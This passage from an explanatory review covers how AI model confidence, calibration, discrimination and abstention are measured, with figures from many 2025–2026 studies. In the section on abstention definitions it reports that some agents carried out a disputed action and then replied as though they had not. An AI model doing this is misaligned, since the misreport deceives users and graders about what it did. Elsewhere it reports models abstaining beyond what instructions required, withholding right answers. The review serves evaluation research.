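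| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94% | 82% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 59% | 84% |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53% | 61% |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 52% (share that were true) | 69% |

Across all question sets, Michael and colleagues report mean stated confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%, an overconfidence of 9 points. These averages depend on how many questions each set contributes. If each set counts equally, they are about 80% and 73%. Data cleaning also affected the mix, because the main analysis kept only questions to which every model had given a usable reply, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. The team also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", and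 those may have included some of the better-judged replies.

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Because these sets differ in much more than difficulty, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. In one question, the model must guess the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, and give the probability that the guess is within five years. Other versions change the sex, the age reached so far and the margin (1, 5, 10 or 20 years). The experimenters calculated each guess's true probability from official US life tables. With a margin of one year, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

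### Is the pattern in the model or in the questions?

Part of the hard-easy effect is arithmetic. Suppose confidence rises only half as fast as accuracy, so that confidence = 0.4 + 0.5 × accuracy. Confidence is then 85% on questions with 90% accuracy, which is too low, and 65% on questions with 50% accuracy, which is too high. Any confidence signal that responds too weakly to difficulty will produce this pattern if the questions range widely enough. Michael and colleagues favour this explanation, which they describe as regression to the mean, over explanations based on motives such as a wish to look competent.

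The way researchers sort questions by difficulty can exaggerate the effect. In the extreme case, if they called every question the model got wrong "hard" and every other question "easy", accuracy would be 0% on the hard questions and 100% on the easy ones. Even a perfectly calibrated model would then look overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones. The comparison between question sets has a mild form of this problem because the same answers are used to rank the sets and to measure overconfidence. LifeEval avoids the problem by basing difficulty on the life tables.

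Difficulty also depends on who is answering. Some results from the study's tables show this:

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3, LSAT-AR | 97% | 82% | −15 |
| GPT-4o, LSAT-AR | 36% | 86% | +50 |
| GPT-o3, BoolQ | 86% | 83% | −3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, BoolQ | 85% | 99% | +14 |

The same logic puzzles were easy for GPT-o3 and hard for GPT-4o. The two models stated similar confidence, so almost all of the difference in their gaps between confidence and accuracy comes from accuracy. GPT-4o's larger gap doesn't show that it tends to express more confidence.

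The BoolQ results are better evidence of a difference in disposition. GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same questions with nearly the same accuracy, yet one was slightly underconfident and the other clearly overconfident. Neither the questions nor their difficulty can explain that difference. The temperature settings might explain a small part of it, since GPT-o3 ran at 1 and the other models at 0.

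For each model in LifeEval, Michael and colleagues also fitted a line to overconfidence against difficulty, which they defined as one minus the best achievable probability of success. For a model that always makes the best guess, a slope of 0 means its confidence falls in step with the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means its confidence does not fall at all. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, with mean confidence near 80%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a slope of 0.18 and DeepSeek-R1 had 0.05. The average slope was 0.17 for the five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and 0.73 for the other six.

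Memorized life tables may explain some of the low slopes. An automatic judge found strong signs of specific table values in more than 70% of DeepSeek-R1's replies and half of GPT-o3's. When the researchers kept only replies without such signs, GPT-o3's slope rose from 0.19 to 0.41, though only 36 replies remained. Memorization is a less likely explanation for Claude Sonnet 3.7's low slope, which was still 0.18 on the 692 replies that showed no sign of the tables.

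The pattern therefore depends on both the model and the questions. A model that is "overconfident by 9 points" on one set of questions could be underconfident on another. The slope is a better candidate for a disposition of the model, because it describes how confidence changes as the questions get harder. So far, though, the evidence for it comes from one unusual task and from models that newer ones have since replaced.

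### Calibration error is not a measure of hallucination

Some benchmarks publish calibration error as a rough indicator of hallucination. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. In the results that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, every model scored below 30% for accuracy and most had calibration errors above 70%. Their two counterexamples to this use of the measure, the models that always report 0% confidence, get the following scores:

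| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Signed gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The Brier score is strictly proper, but it fails in the same way as ECE because it also scores the confidence figures and not the answers. The signed gap shows that the model that is always right is underconfident, but it does not reveal the problem with the model that is always wrong.

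The model that is always wrong arguably does not hallucinate if users can see that it assigns no confidence to any of its answers. Benchmarks often ask for confidence, but an ordinary user may receive only the false answer. Kalai and colleagues add that some users ignore low-confidence warnings, so in many applications it may be better to withhold such answers.

Calibration error can still reveal confident mistakes when a model gets most questions wrong. If a model is right on 10% of questions and has a mean confidence of 80%, its wrong answers must have a mean confidence of at least (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 78%, even if it was fully certain of every right answer. This inference fails on easier questions. In the study by Michael and colleagues, GPT-o3 had an ECE of 0.22 on reading comprehension, where it was right 98% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ECE of only 0.025 on LifeEval, where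 its guesses had a 46% chance of missing.

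## Discrimination and response bias

A model can be calibrated without its confidence helping to identify its errors, as with the model that always reports 0.65. Discrimination and response bias separately affect a model's calibration error. Discrimination is how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Response bias is how readily the model claims to know an answer, regardless of its discrimination.

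### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The worked example on calibration had 50 answers at 0.9 (40 right), 30 at 0.7 (15 right) and 20 at 0.5 (10 right). That makes 65 right answers and 35 wrong ones, or 65 × 35 = 2,275 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 40 × 25 + 15 × 10 = 1,150 of them, and 725 are ties:

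AUROC = (1,150 + 725 / 2) / 2,275 ≈ 0.66

If a model always reports 0.65, every pair is a tie and AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random confidence. A value of 1 means that every correct answer gets higher confidence than every wrong answer, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to get the higher confidence.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A researcher draws the curve by moving a cut-off along the confidence scale and plotting the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. In the example, 40 of the 65 right answers (62%) and 10 of the 35 wrong ones (29%) pass a cut-off of 0.8. The area under the curve equals the pair probability.

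AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so rescaling them can repair calibration without changing AUROC. Replacing each figure with its group's accuracy, as before, reduces the example's ECE to 0 and leaves AUROC at 0.66. (This merges two groups, but they had the same accuracy, so AUROC is unaffected.) *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives an extreme case in which someone who reports 100% for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one has perfect discrimination and very poor calibration. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports a milder case from a real model, Microsoft-Decision-1, which had an AUROC of 0.811 on examination questions and an ECE of 0.331.

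A confidence signal can have a reasonable AUROC and still be unusable. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, but only 3% to 13% of confidence reports were below the top of the scale, and no cut-off can separate answers that have the same confidence. AUROC is also undefined when a model makes no errors, as happened with one model over 108 trials in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026). The rheumatology study reports AUROC only for models with at least five right and five wrong answers, which excluded GPT-6 Sol on one set of questions because it made too few mistakes.

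### Comparing 33 models

The broadest comparison is *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), which covers 33 models tested in March and April 2026. Each model received up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and answered each with a letter and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Accuracy did not determine the AUROC ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both answered about 95% of questions correctly, but Gemini's AUROC was only 0.731. The small open model GPT-oss-20B scored 0.793, well above GPT-5.4 at 0.649. The models' scores on two random halves of the questions correlated at 0.87, so the differences between models were mostly not due to chance.

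They may still be specific to this way of asking. Twenty of the models had also taken a test in which they chose, after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. The rank correlation between AUROC on the two tests was 0.00. The handling of missing confidence figures also affects AUROC. The first version of the *Atlas* gave GPT-oss-120B an AUROC of 0.530 because the software had entered 50 for the 980 of 1,500 replies in which it found no confidence figure. Without those entries, the AUROC was 0.800.

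AUROC can rise for two different reasons. Cacioli separated them by tracking the questions that an older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence.

| Change of model | AUROC | Old confident errors now right | Change in confidence on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | 0.708 to 0.798 | 35% of 80 | −7.9 points |
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 to 0.771 | 83% of 321 | −2.7 points (not significant) |

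Opus 4.5 was less confident about the errors it still made. Gemma 4 improved mainly by making fewer errors, and its average confidence was 91% on the questions it got wrong that Gemma 3 had got right. Gemma 4's higher AUROC is therefore poor evidence that it had become better at assigning low confidence to its errors.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception, offers a way to separate discrimination from bias when the response is a simple yes or no. An observer decides whether a faint signal was present. The hit rate H is the share of signals that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of trials without a signal on which the observer reports one anyway. Two quantities follow:

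sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1, z(0.16) ≈ −1 and z(0.023) ≈ −2. The theory assumes that the evidence for a signal forms two bell curves of equal width, one for trials with a signal and one for trials without. d′ is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations, and c is the position of the observer's cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

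To apply this to abstention, let the "signal" be that the model would get the question wrong. Abstaining on such a question is a hit, and abstaining on a question the model would get right is a false alarm. Suppose two models each face 100 questions of each kind.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.16 | 0.023 |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| c | 0 | 1.0 |
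| Right answers given | 84 | 98 |
| Wrong answers given | 16 | 50 |

The models distinguish the two kinds of question equally well, but D abstains only when the evidence of a likely error is much stronger. It gives 14 more right answers than C and 34 more wrong ones. A positive c here means a bias against abstaining, and the sign is reversed in studies that treat answering as the response.

In the opening example, Model B withheld 35 of its 40 wrong answers (a hit rate of 0.875) and 15 of its 60 right ones (a false-alarm rate of 0.25). That gives d′ ≈ 1.8 and c ≈ −0.2, a slight lean towards abstaining. Model A never abstained, so both of its rates are 0, z is infinite, and its sensitivity can't be estimated from its choices.

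With real models, researchers need a second run without abstention to find out which withheld answers would have been wrong. In Kalai and colleagues' two runs of GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, the model got 16.0% right when it could abstain and 21.8% when it could not, which allows a rough estimate of d′ and c. If the answers it gave in the first run were equally accurate in the second, then per 100 questions it withheld 5.8 of 21.8 right answers and 57.4 of 78.2 wrong ones, so d′ is about 1.25 and c about 0. On this estimate, it abstained often because it couldn't answer many of the questions, not because it was biased towards abstaining.

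A strong response bias can hide real sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot test in which four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. No model labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI under any of five prompts. Yet the confidence ratings of Claude Opus 4.6 ordered the messages correctly in 69% to 90% of human-AI pairs, depending on the prompt, so it could tell them apart fairly well even though it rarely answered "AI". For GPT-5.4-mini the figure was 20% to 34%, which is worse than chance. Response bias cannot explain that result, because a stricter criterion affects human and AI messages alike. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in tool use, where two models had almost equal accuracy although one rarely called the tool and the other usually did.

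### Moving the criterion

If sensitivity and criterion are separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Servajean and Servajean tested this on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 with three two-choice tasks: whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Some prompts warned that one of the two answers would be high-risk if wrong. In every task, GPT-5's criterion was below −0.6 when the warning was about one answer and above 0.6 when it was about the other. The other two models' criteria also mostly shifted in the appropriate direction. Sensitivity changed clearly in only 4 of 27 comparisons, but one of those changes was 41%, so the separation was not perfect.

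Changing the temperature moved both the criterion and AUROC in tests by Cacioli (2026), reported in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*. The tests covered three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, with confidence measured as the logarithm of the token confidence defined earlier. Temperature affects only how tokens are picked, not what the model has learned, so it could plausibly have moved c and left AUROC unchanged. Instead, AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest temperature and the highest, while accuracy fell. For Llama-3-8B base, accuracy on trivia questions fell from 59% to 34%.

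The analogy with human observers fails because raising the temperature can change a model's answer, such as which footballer it names, whereas a person who becomes more cautious is still looking at the same faint light. AUROC rose because higher temperatures spread out the confidence values, which separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. The rise does not mean that the models had more knowledge.

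### When the bell curves do not fit

The calculation of d′ for models C and D assumes that the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong answers form bell curves of equal width. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn against this assumption. If the evidence for each choice in a two-choice task forms such a curve, the evidence behind right and wrong answers does not, so a change in bias can look like a change in sensitivity.

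Free-text answers have no such underlying pair of choices, so researchers have to check the shapes directly. Cacioli (2026) did so in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* for four open models on trivia questions, again using this token-based confidence. Bell curves fitted well, but their widths differed. The curve for wrong answers was 0.78 times as wide as the curve for right answers for Mistral-7B, and 1.18 times as wide for Llama-3-8B base.

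This makes d′ depend on the threshold. On Mistral's fitted curve, a threshold that accepts half of the wrong answers gives a d′ of about 1.0, and one that accepts 5% of them gives about 1.4, although the confidence scores are the same. Two models with equal d′ at different thresholds, like C and D, may therefore differ in sensitivity. AUROC avoids this problem because it covers every threshold and assumes no particular shape, but it requires graded confidence, not just a choice to answer or abstain.

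An alternative called dₐ allows for unequal widths, but it can be unstable. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Mistral had a higher dₐ than Llama-3-8B Instruct (1.97 against 1.39) and a slightly worse ECE (0.112 against 0.089). Cacioli concluded that Mistral discriminated better and that ECE did not show this. But Mistral's AUROC was lower (0.713 against 0.773), and its dₐ depended heavily on how the analysis grouped the confidence values. In the later study, which used different groups and graded the same answers better, dₐ was 1.12 for Mistral and 1.35 for Llama. ECE does not measure discrimination, but this pair of models is a poor example of that limitation.

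### Allowing for the difficulty of the task

AUROC tends to be higher on easier tasks. Fleming and Lau explain why with the example of a person who guesses on every trial of a two-choice task. Half of the answers are right, but only by luck, so confidence ratings could not distinguish them from the wrong ones. As the person gets better at the task, they have more evidence on which to base their confidence ratings. The table shows the highest AUROC that an ideal observer can reach, where an ideal observer uses all the evidence and has no preference for either choice.

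| d′ on the task | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Meta-d′ inverts this relation. It is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If a model has a d′ of 3 on the task but its confidence has an AUROC of only 0.80, its meta-d′ is about 2, and the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 2/3. The usual method fits the full set of ratings and allows for a preference between the choices. A ratio of 1 means confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answer, and 0.7 means 30% of it is lost. Researchers call the ratio "metacognitive efficiency", but the term does not imply awareness here.

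Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested the correction on human data. As tasks became easier, AUROC and meta-d′ both rose by more than two standard deviations, while the ratio meta-d′/d′ fell slightly, by about 0.2. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′, which the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) also lists as an option, overcorrected more. Even with 400 trials a day, a person's ratio on one day poorly predicted their ratio on another.

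Servajean and Servajean measured the ratio on their three tasks, using 10,000 or 20,000 trials per model and task and a confidence scale from 1 to 5. The ratio ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90, so none of the models used all the available evidence. AUROC followed d′ closely, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed between tasks but the ratio did not, which suggests that the differences in AUROC came from the tasks. Mistral on speech and writing had a higher ratio than DeepSeek on positive and negative sentences, but a lower AUROC.

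The two measures mostly agreed in comparisons between models on the same task, so the correction is most useful for comparisons across tasks or between models whose accuracy differs widely.

### Free-text answers

Meta-d′ applies to tasks with two choices, because d′ has to be computed from the choice and meta-d′ from the confidence. An open question such as "Which Dutch player scored?" has no such choice. A researcher can still compute both measures by labelling each answer right or wrong, but *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* argues that the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ then loses its meaning. Both measures come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so the ratio stays near 1 unless the bell curves for right and wrong answers differ in width.

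A related problem affects the study by Dai and Wang, which used this ratio to measure how informative confidence was on different scales. Most of their questions did not offer just two choices, and they calculated d′, like meta-d′, from confidence. The table gives their results on the 0–100 scale. The last column is meta-d′ divided by the ratio.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Ratio | Implied d′ |
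|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 2.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76% | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 2.01 |
| Qwen3-235B | 79% | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.94 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 72% | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 2.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 1.92 |
| Qwen3-30B | 68% | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 1.97 |

The implied d′ is close to 2 for every model, although accuracy varies by 13 points. Dividing by d′ therefore corrects for very little, which helps explain why the ratio ranks the models exactly as AUROC does. ECE gives the same order apart from one tie. These figures support a ranking by discrimination, but not a claim about efficiency adjusted for task performance.

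*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* replaces the ratio with a measure that needs no bell curves and no two-choice task:

metacognitive information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right before its confidence is known, and I is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. In the worked example, 65% of the answers are right, so H is 0.934 bits. Of the 50 answers at 0.9 confidence, 80% are right, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.722 bits. Half of the other 50 are right, which leaves 1 bit. The average is 0.861 bits, so knowing the confidence reduces the uncertainty by 0.073 bits, or about 8%.

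The study covers 224,000 trials with four models. These are the results for trivia questions at temperature 1:

| Model | Accuracy | Metacognitive information | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.847 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.833 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.792 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.760 |

The most accurate model had the least informative confidence, but this is not a general rule. The rank correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information was −0.80 on these questions and 0.00 on a second set. An earlier version of the study reported −1.00 and ranked Mistral first. Its automatic grader often marked correct answers wrong when they appeared inside longer sentences, and Mistral tended to write long replies. Better grading raised Mistral's accuracy by 13 points and moved it to third place. A human check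 found that 18% of the answers the new grader rejected were correct.

With the corrected grades, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 had little effect on metacognitive information in three of the four models, although accuracy fell. In the fourth, Llama-3-8B base, confidence became considerably more informative as the temperature rose.

Cacioli also tested whether metacognitive information predicts how much accuracy a model gains by answering only the half of the questions on which it is most confident. Llama-3-8B base gained 26.3 percentage points, Llama-3-8B Instruct 24.4 and Gemma-2 17.4. Across the four models, the rank correlation was 1.00, up from 0.80 with the faulty grades. With four models, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24. AUROC ranks the models identically, so it predicts the gain equally well.

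The gain also depends on how much room a model has to improve. Even with perfect discrimination, Gemma-2 could gain only 37.3 points, because it was already right 62.7% of the time. Llama-3-8B base could gain 47.8 points. Llama-3-8B Instruct achieved the largest share of its possible gain, 59%, compared with 55% for the base model and 47% for Gemma-2.

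## Abstention and the implicit threshold

Researchers agree that "I don't know" is an abstention, but they disagree about how to classify many other cautious replies. Their choice affects any estimate of how confident a model must be before it answers, because such estimates start from a count of the model's abstentions.

### What counts as abstaining

SimpleQA grades a hedged answer as an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention more broadly, as not answering directly. This can include expressing uncertainty, adding caveats, pointing out that a question has no answer, or answering only part of it. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a banking interface. In its test, an agent abstains if it refuses or asks for clarification and does not carry out the disputed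 action.

The replies in this table are imaginary.

| Question | Reply | Kind of reply | Abstention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in 2022? | "I don't know." | Plain abstention | Yes |
| The same | "Probably Wout Weghorst, but I'm not certain." | Hedged answer | Not on SimpleQA, arguably on AbstentionBench |
| My dog needs 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much should I give her? | "How much does she weigh?" | Request for clarification | Yes on AbstentionBench |
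| The same | "50 mg, if she weighs 10 kg." | Conditional answer | Arguable |
| Which Dutch player scored in the 2022 final? | "None. Argentina played France." | Correction of a false premise | Yes on AbstentionBench, though it settles the question |
| How do I make a nerve agent? | "I can't help with that." | Safety refusal | No |

A confidence threshold can explain the first two replies in the table, but not the correction to the question about the final or the request for the dog's weight. Those two have little to do with low confidence, since the model may be certain who played in the final and may have all the information it needs about the drug.

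Kirichenko and colleagues used a small language model to identify abstentions, and it matched human labels 88% of the time. More detailed rules seem to improve this agreement. Three members of Liu and Zhang's team labelled 200 agent replies, and all three agreed on 91.5% of them. Their automatic judge differed from the majority on only four replies, each of which it marked as an abstention when most of the people did not. In earlier rounds, the judge had missed abstentions in which the agent did the safe part of a task and refused the rest, so the team rewrote the rules to include them.

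The definition of abstention can greatly change a model's score. Some agents stop before the disputed action but don't tell the user that anything is wrong. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure, because the user has nothing to act on. Under that rule, Kimi K2.5 abstained correctly on 52% of the tasks it should have declined, but the figure would be 91% if silent halts counted as abstentions. In 2.6% of runs on such tasks, the agent carried out the action and then replied as though it hadn't, so a grader who read only the reply would have recorded an abstention.

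### When abstaining pays

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention scores 0. If the probability of being right is q, the average score for answering is:

q × 1 − (1 − q) × L = q(1 + L) − L

This is at least 0, the score for abstaining, when:

q ≥ L / (1 + L)

The engineer C. K. Chow published the general form of this rule in 1970, for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an unclear input instead of classifying it. The best threshold depends only on the cost of an error:

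| Cost of an error (L) | Best threshold | Average score for answering at q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

Abstaining can have value of its own, for instance when a human expert then takes over. If an abstention is worth *a* points, the threshold becomes (*L* + *a*) / (1 + *L*). With *L* = 1, increasing *a* from 0 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 50% to 75%.

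The rule works only if q is accurate. The model in the worked example on calibration gave 50 answers at 0.9 confidence (40 right), 30 at 0.7 (15 right) and 20 at 0.5 (10 right). If it applies the rule to its own confidence figures, it gets these scores:

| L | Threshold | Questions answered | Score | Score if it answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 50 | 10 | −40 |
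| 9 | 0.9 | 50 | −50 | −250 |

At L = 9, the model would have done better to abstain on all 100 questions and score 0. Only 80% of the answers it gave at 0.9 confidence were right, below the 90% threshold. The threshold was correct, and the loss came entirely from poor calibration.

### Error against coverage

A stricter threshold reduces coverage, the share of questions that the model answers, and should also reduce the share of those answers that are wrong. The same example gives three combinations:

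| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 35% |

A risk–coverage curve plots error rate against coverage, with one point for each possible threshold. If confidence carried no information, the curve would be flat at 35%. With perfect discrimination, the error rate would be 0 up to 65% coverage and would then climb to 35% at full coverage. Like AUROC, the curve does not change with recalibration.

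A lower error rate among attempted answers doesn't show that one model discriminates better than another, because the model may simply answer fewer questions. GPT-5-mini's two runs on SimpleQA, for example, had error rates of about 57% at 37% coverage and 78% at 98.5% coverage.

### Inferring a threshold from behaviour

Models don't normally come with a stated threshold, but researchers can estimate one. They first measure confidence in each answer when the model has no option to abstain, then repeat the questions with that option and record when the model uses it. Finally, they fit a logistic curve to the results:

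P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((c − T) / s))

Here c is the confidence and T is the implicit threshold, the confidence at which the model is as likely to abstain as to answer. The parameter s describes how consistently the model applies this threshold. If s is close to 0, the model almost always abstains below T and almost always answers above it. If s is large, the abstention rate changes gradually over a wide range of confidence centered on T.

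*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* applies this method to several models. For Gemma 3 27B, the fitted curve has T = 0.384 and s = 0.18 on questions of average difficulty, which gives these abstention rates:

| Confidence | 25% | 38% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of abstaining | 68% | 50% | 23% | 9% |

The questions had four options, so confidence in the best one could not fall below 25%. Even at that minimum, Gemma would answer about one question in three.

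### Four models on multiple-choice SimpleQA

The study by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) had four phases. In phase 1, each model answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form. A smaller model had written the three wrong options, and some were easy to reject, such as "Golden Gate" for a question about who won an engineering award in 2010. The experimenters measured each model's confidence from the probabilities of the four answer numbers and calibrated it on a separate 1,000 questions. Phase 2 repeated the main questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Phase 3 altered the internal states of one model, and phase 4 put a threshold in the prompt.

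The table shows the results of the first two phases. Its last column gives the value of L for which each implicit threshold would be the best one under Chow's rule.

| Model | Right in phase 1 | Right in phase 2 | Wrong in phase 2 | Abstained | Implicit threshold | Matching L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 77% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 74% | 2.9 |
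| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 68% | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 38% | 0.6 |

These thresholds apply to a prompt that strongly encouraged abstaining. It included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, and added "It's better to be safe than sorry." A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, still abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the experimenters left it out of the analysis. The results therefore cover only models that responded to the prompt, and are little evidence of how often any of them would abstain without encouragement.

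In phase 2, GPT-4o withheld about 34 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 23 wrong ones, assuming it had been equally accurate in phase 1 on the questions it still answered. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Accuracy on the questions it did answer rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. GPT-4o could have chosen better which questions to answer by using its phase 1 confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.75. Assuming equally wide bell curves of confidence for right and wrong answers, a rough calculation suggests that answering the same number of questions, starting with those it was most confident about, would have given an accuracy of about 82%.

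GPT-4o's threshold of 77% is also uncertain. The published coefficients for a curve fitted to confidence alone give a midpoint of 56%. The 77% figure seems to come from a fit that includes other properties of the questions.

These thresholds depend on the confidence scale. The models' raw probabilities were far too extreme, so the experimenters divided the underlying scores by a constant, 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek, before converting them to probabilities. With only two options, a corrected confidence of 77% for GPT-4o would correspond to a raw probability of about 99.3%.

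### Confidence against rival explanations

A model could abstain because a question looks hard, without using its confidence in a particular answer. The experimenters tested three explanations of this kind for abstention. They measured each question's difficulty as the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that answered it correctly with the options shuffled. They also measured how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and summarised the question's topic and wording in ten numbers.

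For GPT-4o, confidence predicted abstention much better than the other factors did. On a measure of fit where 0 means no better than a constant guess, confidence scored 0.106, compared with 0.019 for difficulty, 0.017 for topic and wording, and 0.005 for the Wikipedia match. A rise of 10 points in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. Once the fit included confidence, difficulty added little for GPT-4o, DeepSeek or Qwen, but it still mattered for Gemma.

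A score of 0.106 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Adding verbal confidence, which each model gave by rating its phase 1 answers on a ten-label scale, improved the prediction of abstention for all four models. These ratings were worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75. Abstention therefore doesn't depend on a single confidence measure passing a threshold. The implicit threshold summarises a model's behaviour on one scale, and the same model will have one threshold for token confidence and another for verbal confidence.

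### Changing confidence from the inside

Correlation can't show that confidence causes abstention, so in phase 3 the experimenters altered Gemma 3 27B's internal activity, a technique called activation steering. They chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On half of them, its confidence in the answer was far above its confidence in abstaining, and on the other half the margin was small. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two halves, then added or subtracted it while Gemma processed 500 other questions.

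Steering Gemma's confidence had a large effect on how often it abstained. It abstained on 28% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering.

The experimenters attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that connects confidence with abstention. The 67% figure is hard to interpret because the measure of the shift comes close to restating the outcome. It is the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the abstention option's probability, and Gemma abstains whenever the abstention option has the highest probability. The choice of questions raises a similar concern, because the two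 halves differed in both Gemma's confidence in the answer and how close it was to abstaining. Steering clearly shows that this pattern of internal activity controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern represents the chance of being right.

### Thresholds in the prompt

In phase 4, the prompt included an instruction to answer only if confidence was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. A model that followed this instruction exactly and had 80% confidence in an answer would give it at any threshold below 80% and abstain at any threshold above 80%. The table shows the threshold at which each model switched from answering to abstaining, and the value of s in percentage points.

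| Model | Stated threshold at which it abstains half the time, at 80% confidence | s |
|---|---|---|
| Exact compliance | 80% | 0 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76% | 39 |
| Qwen 80B | 67% | 29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 31 |

All four models were more cautious than the instruction required at this level of confidence. GPT-4o also gave its own confidence too much weight. An extra 10 points of confidence should raise the switching point by 10 points, but it raised GPT-4o's by 18 and Gemma's by about 7.

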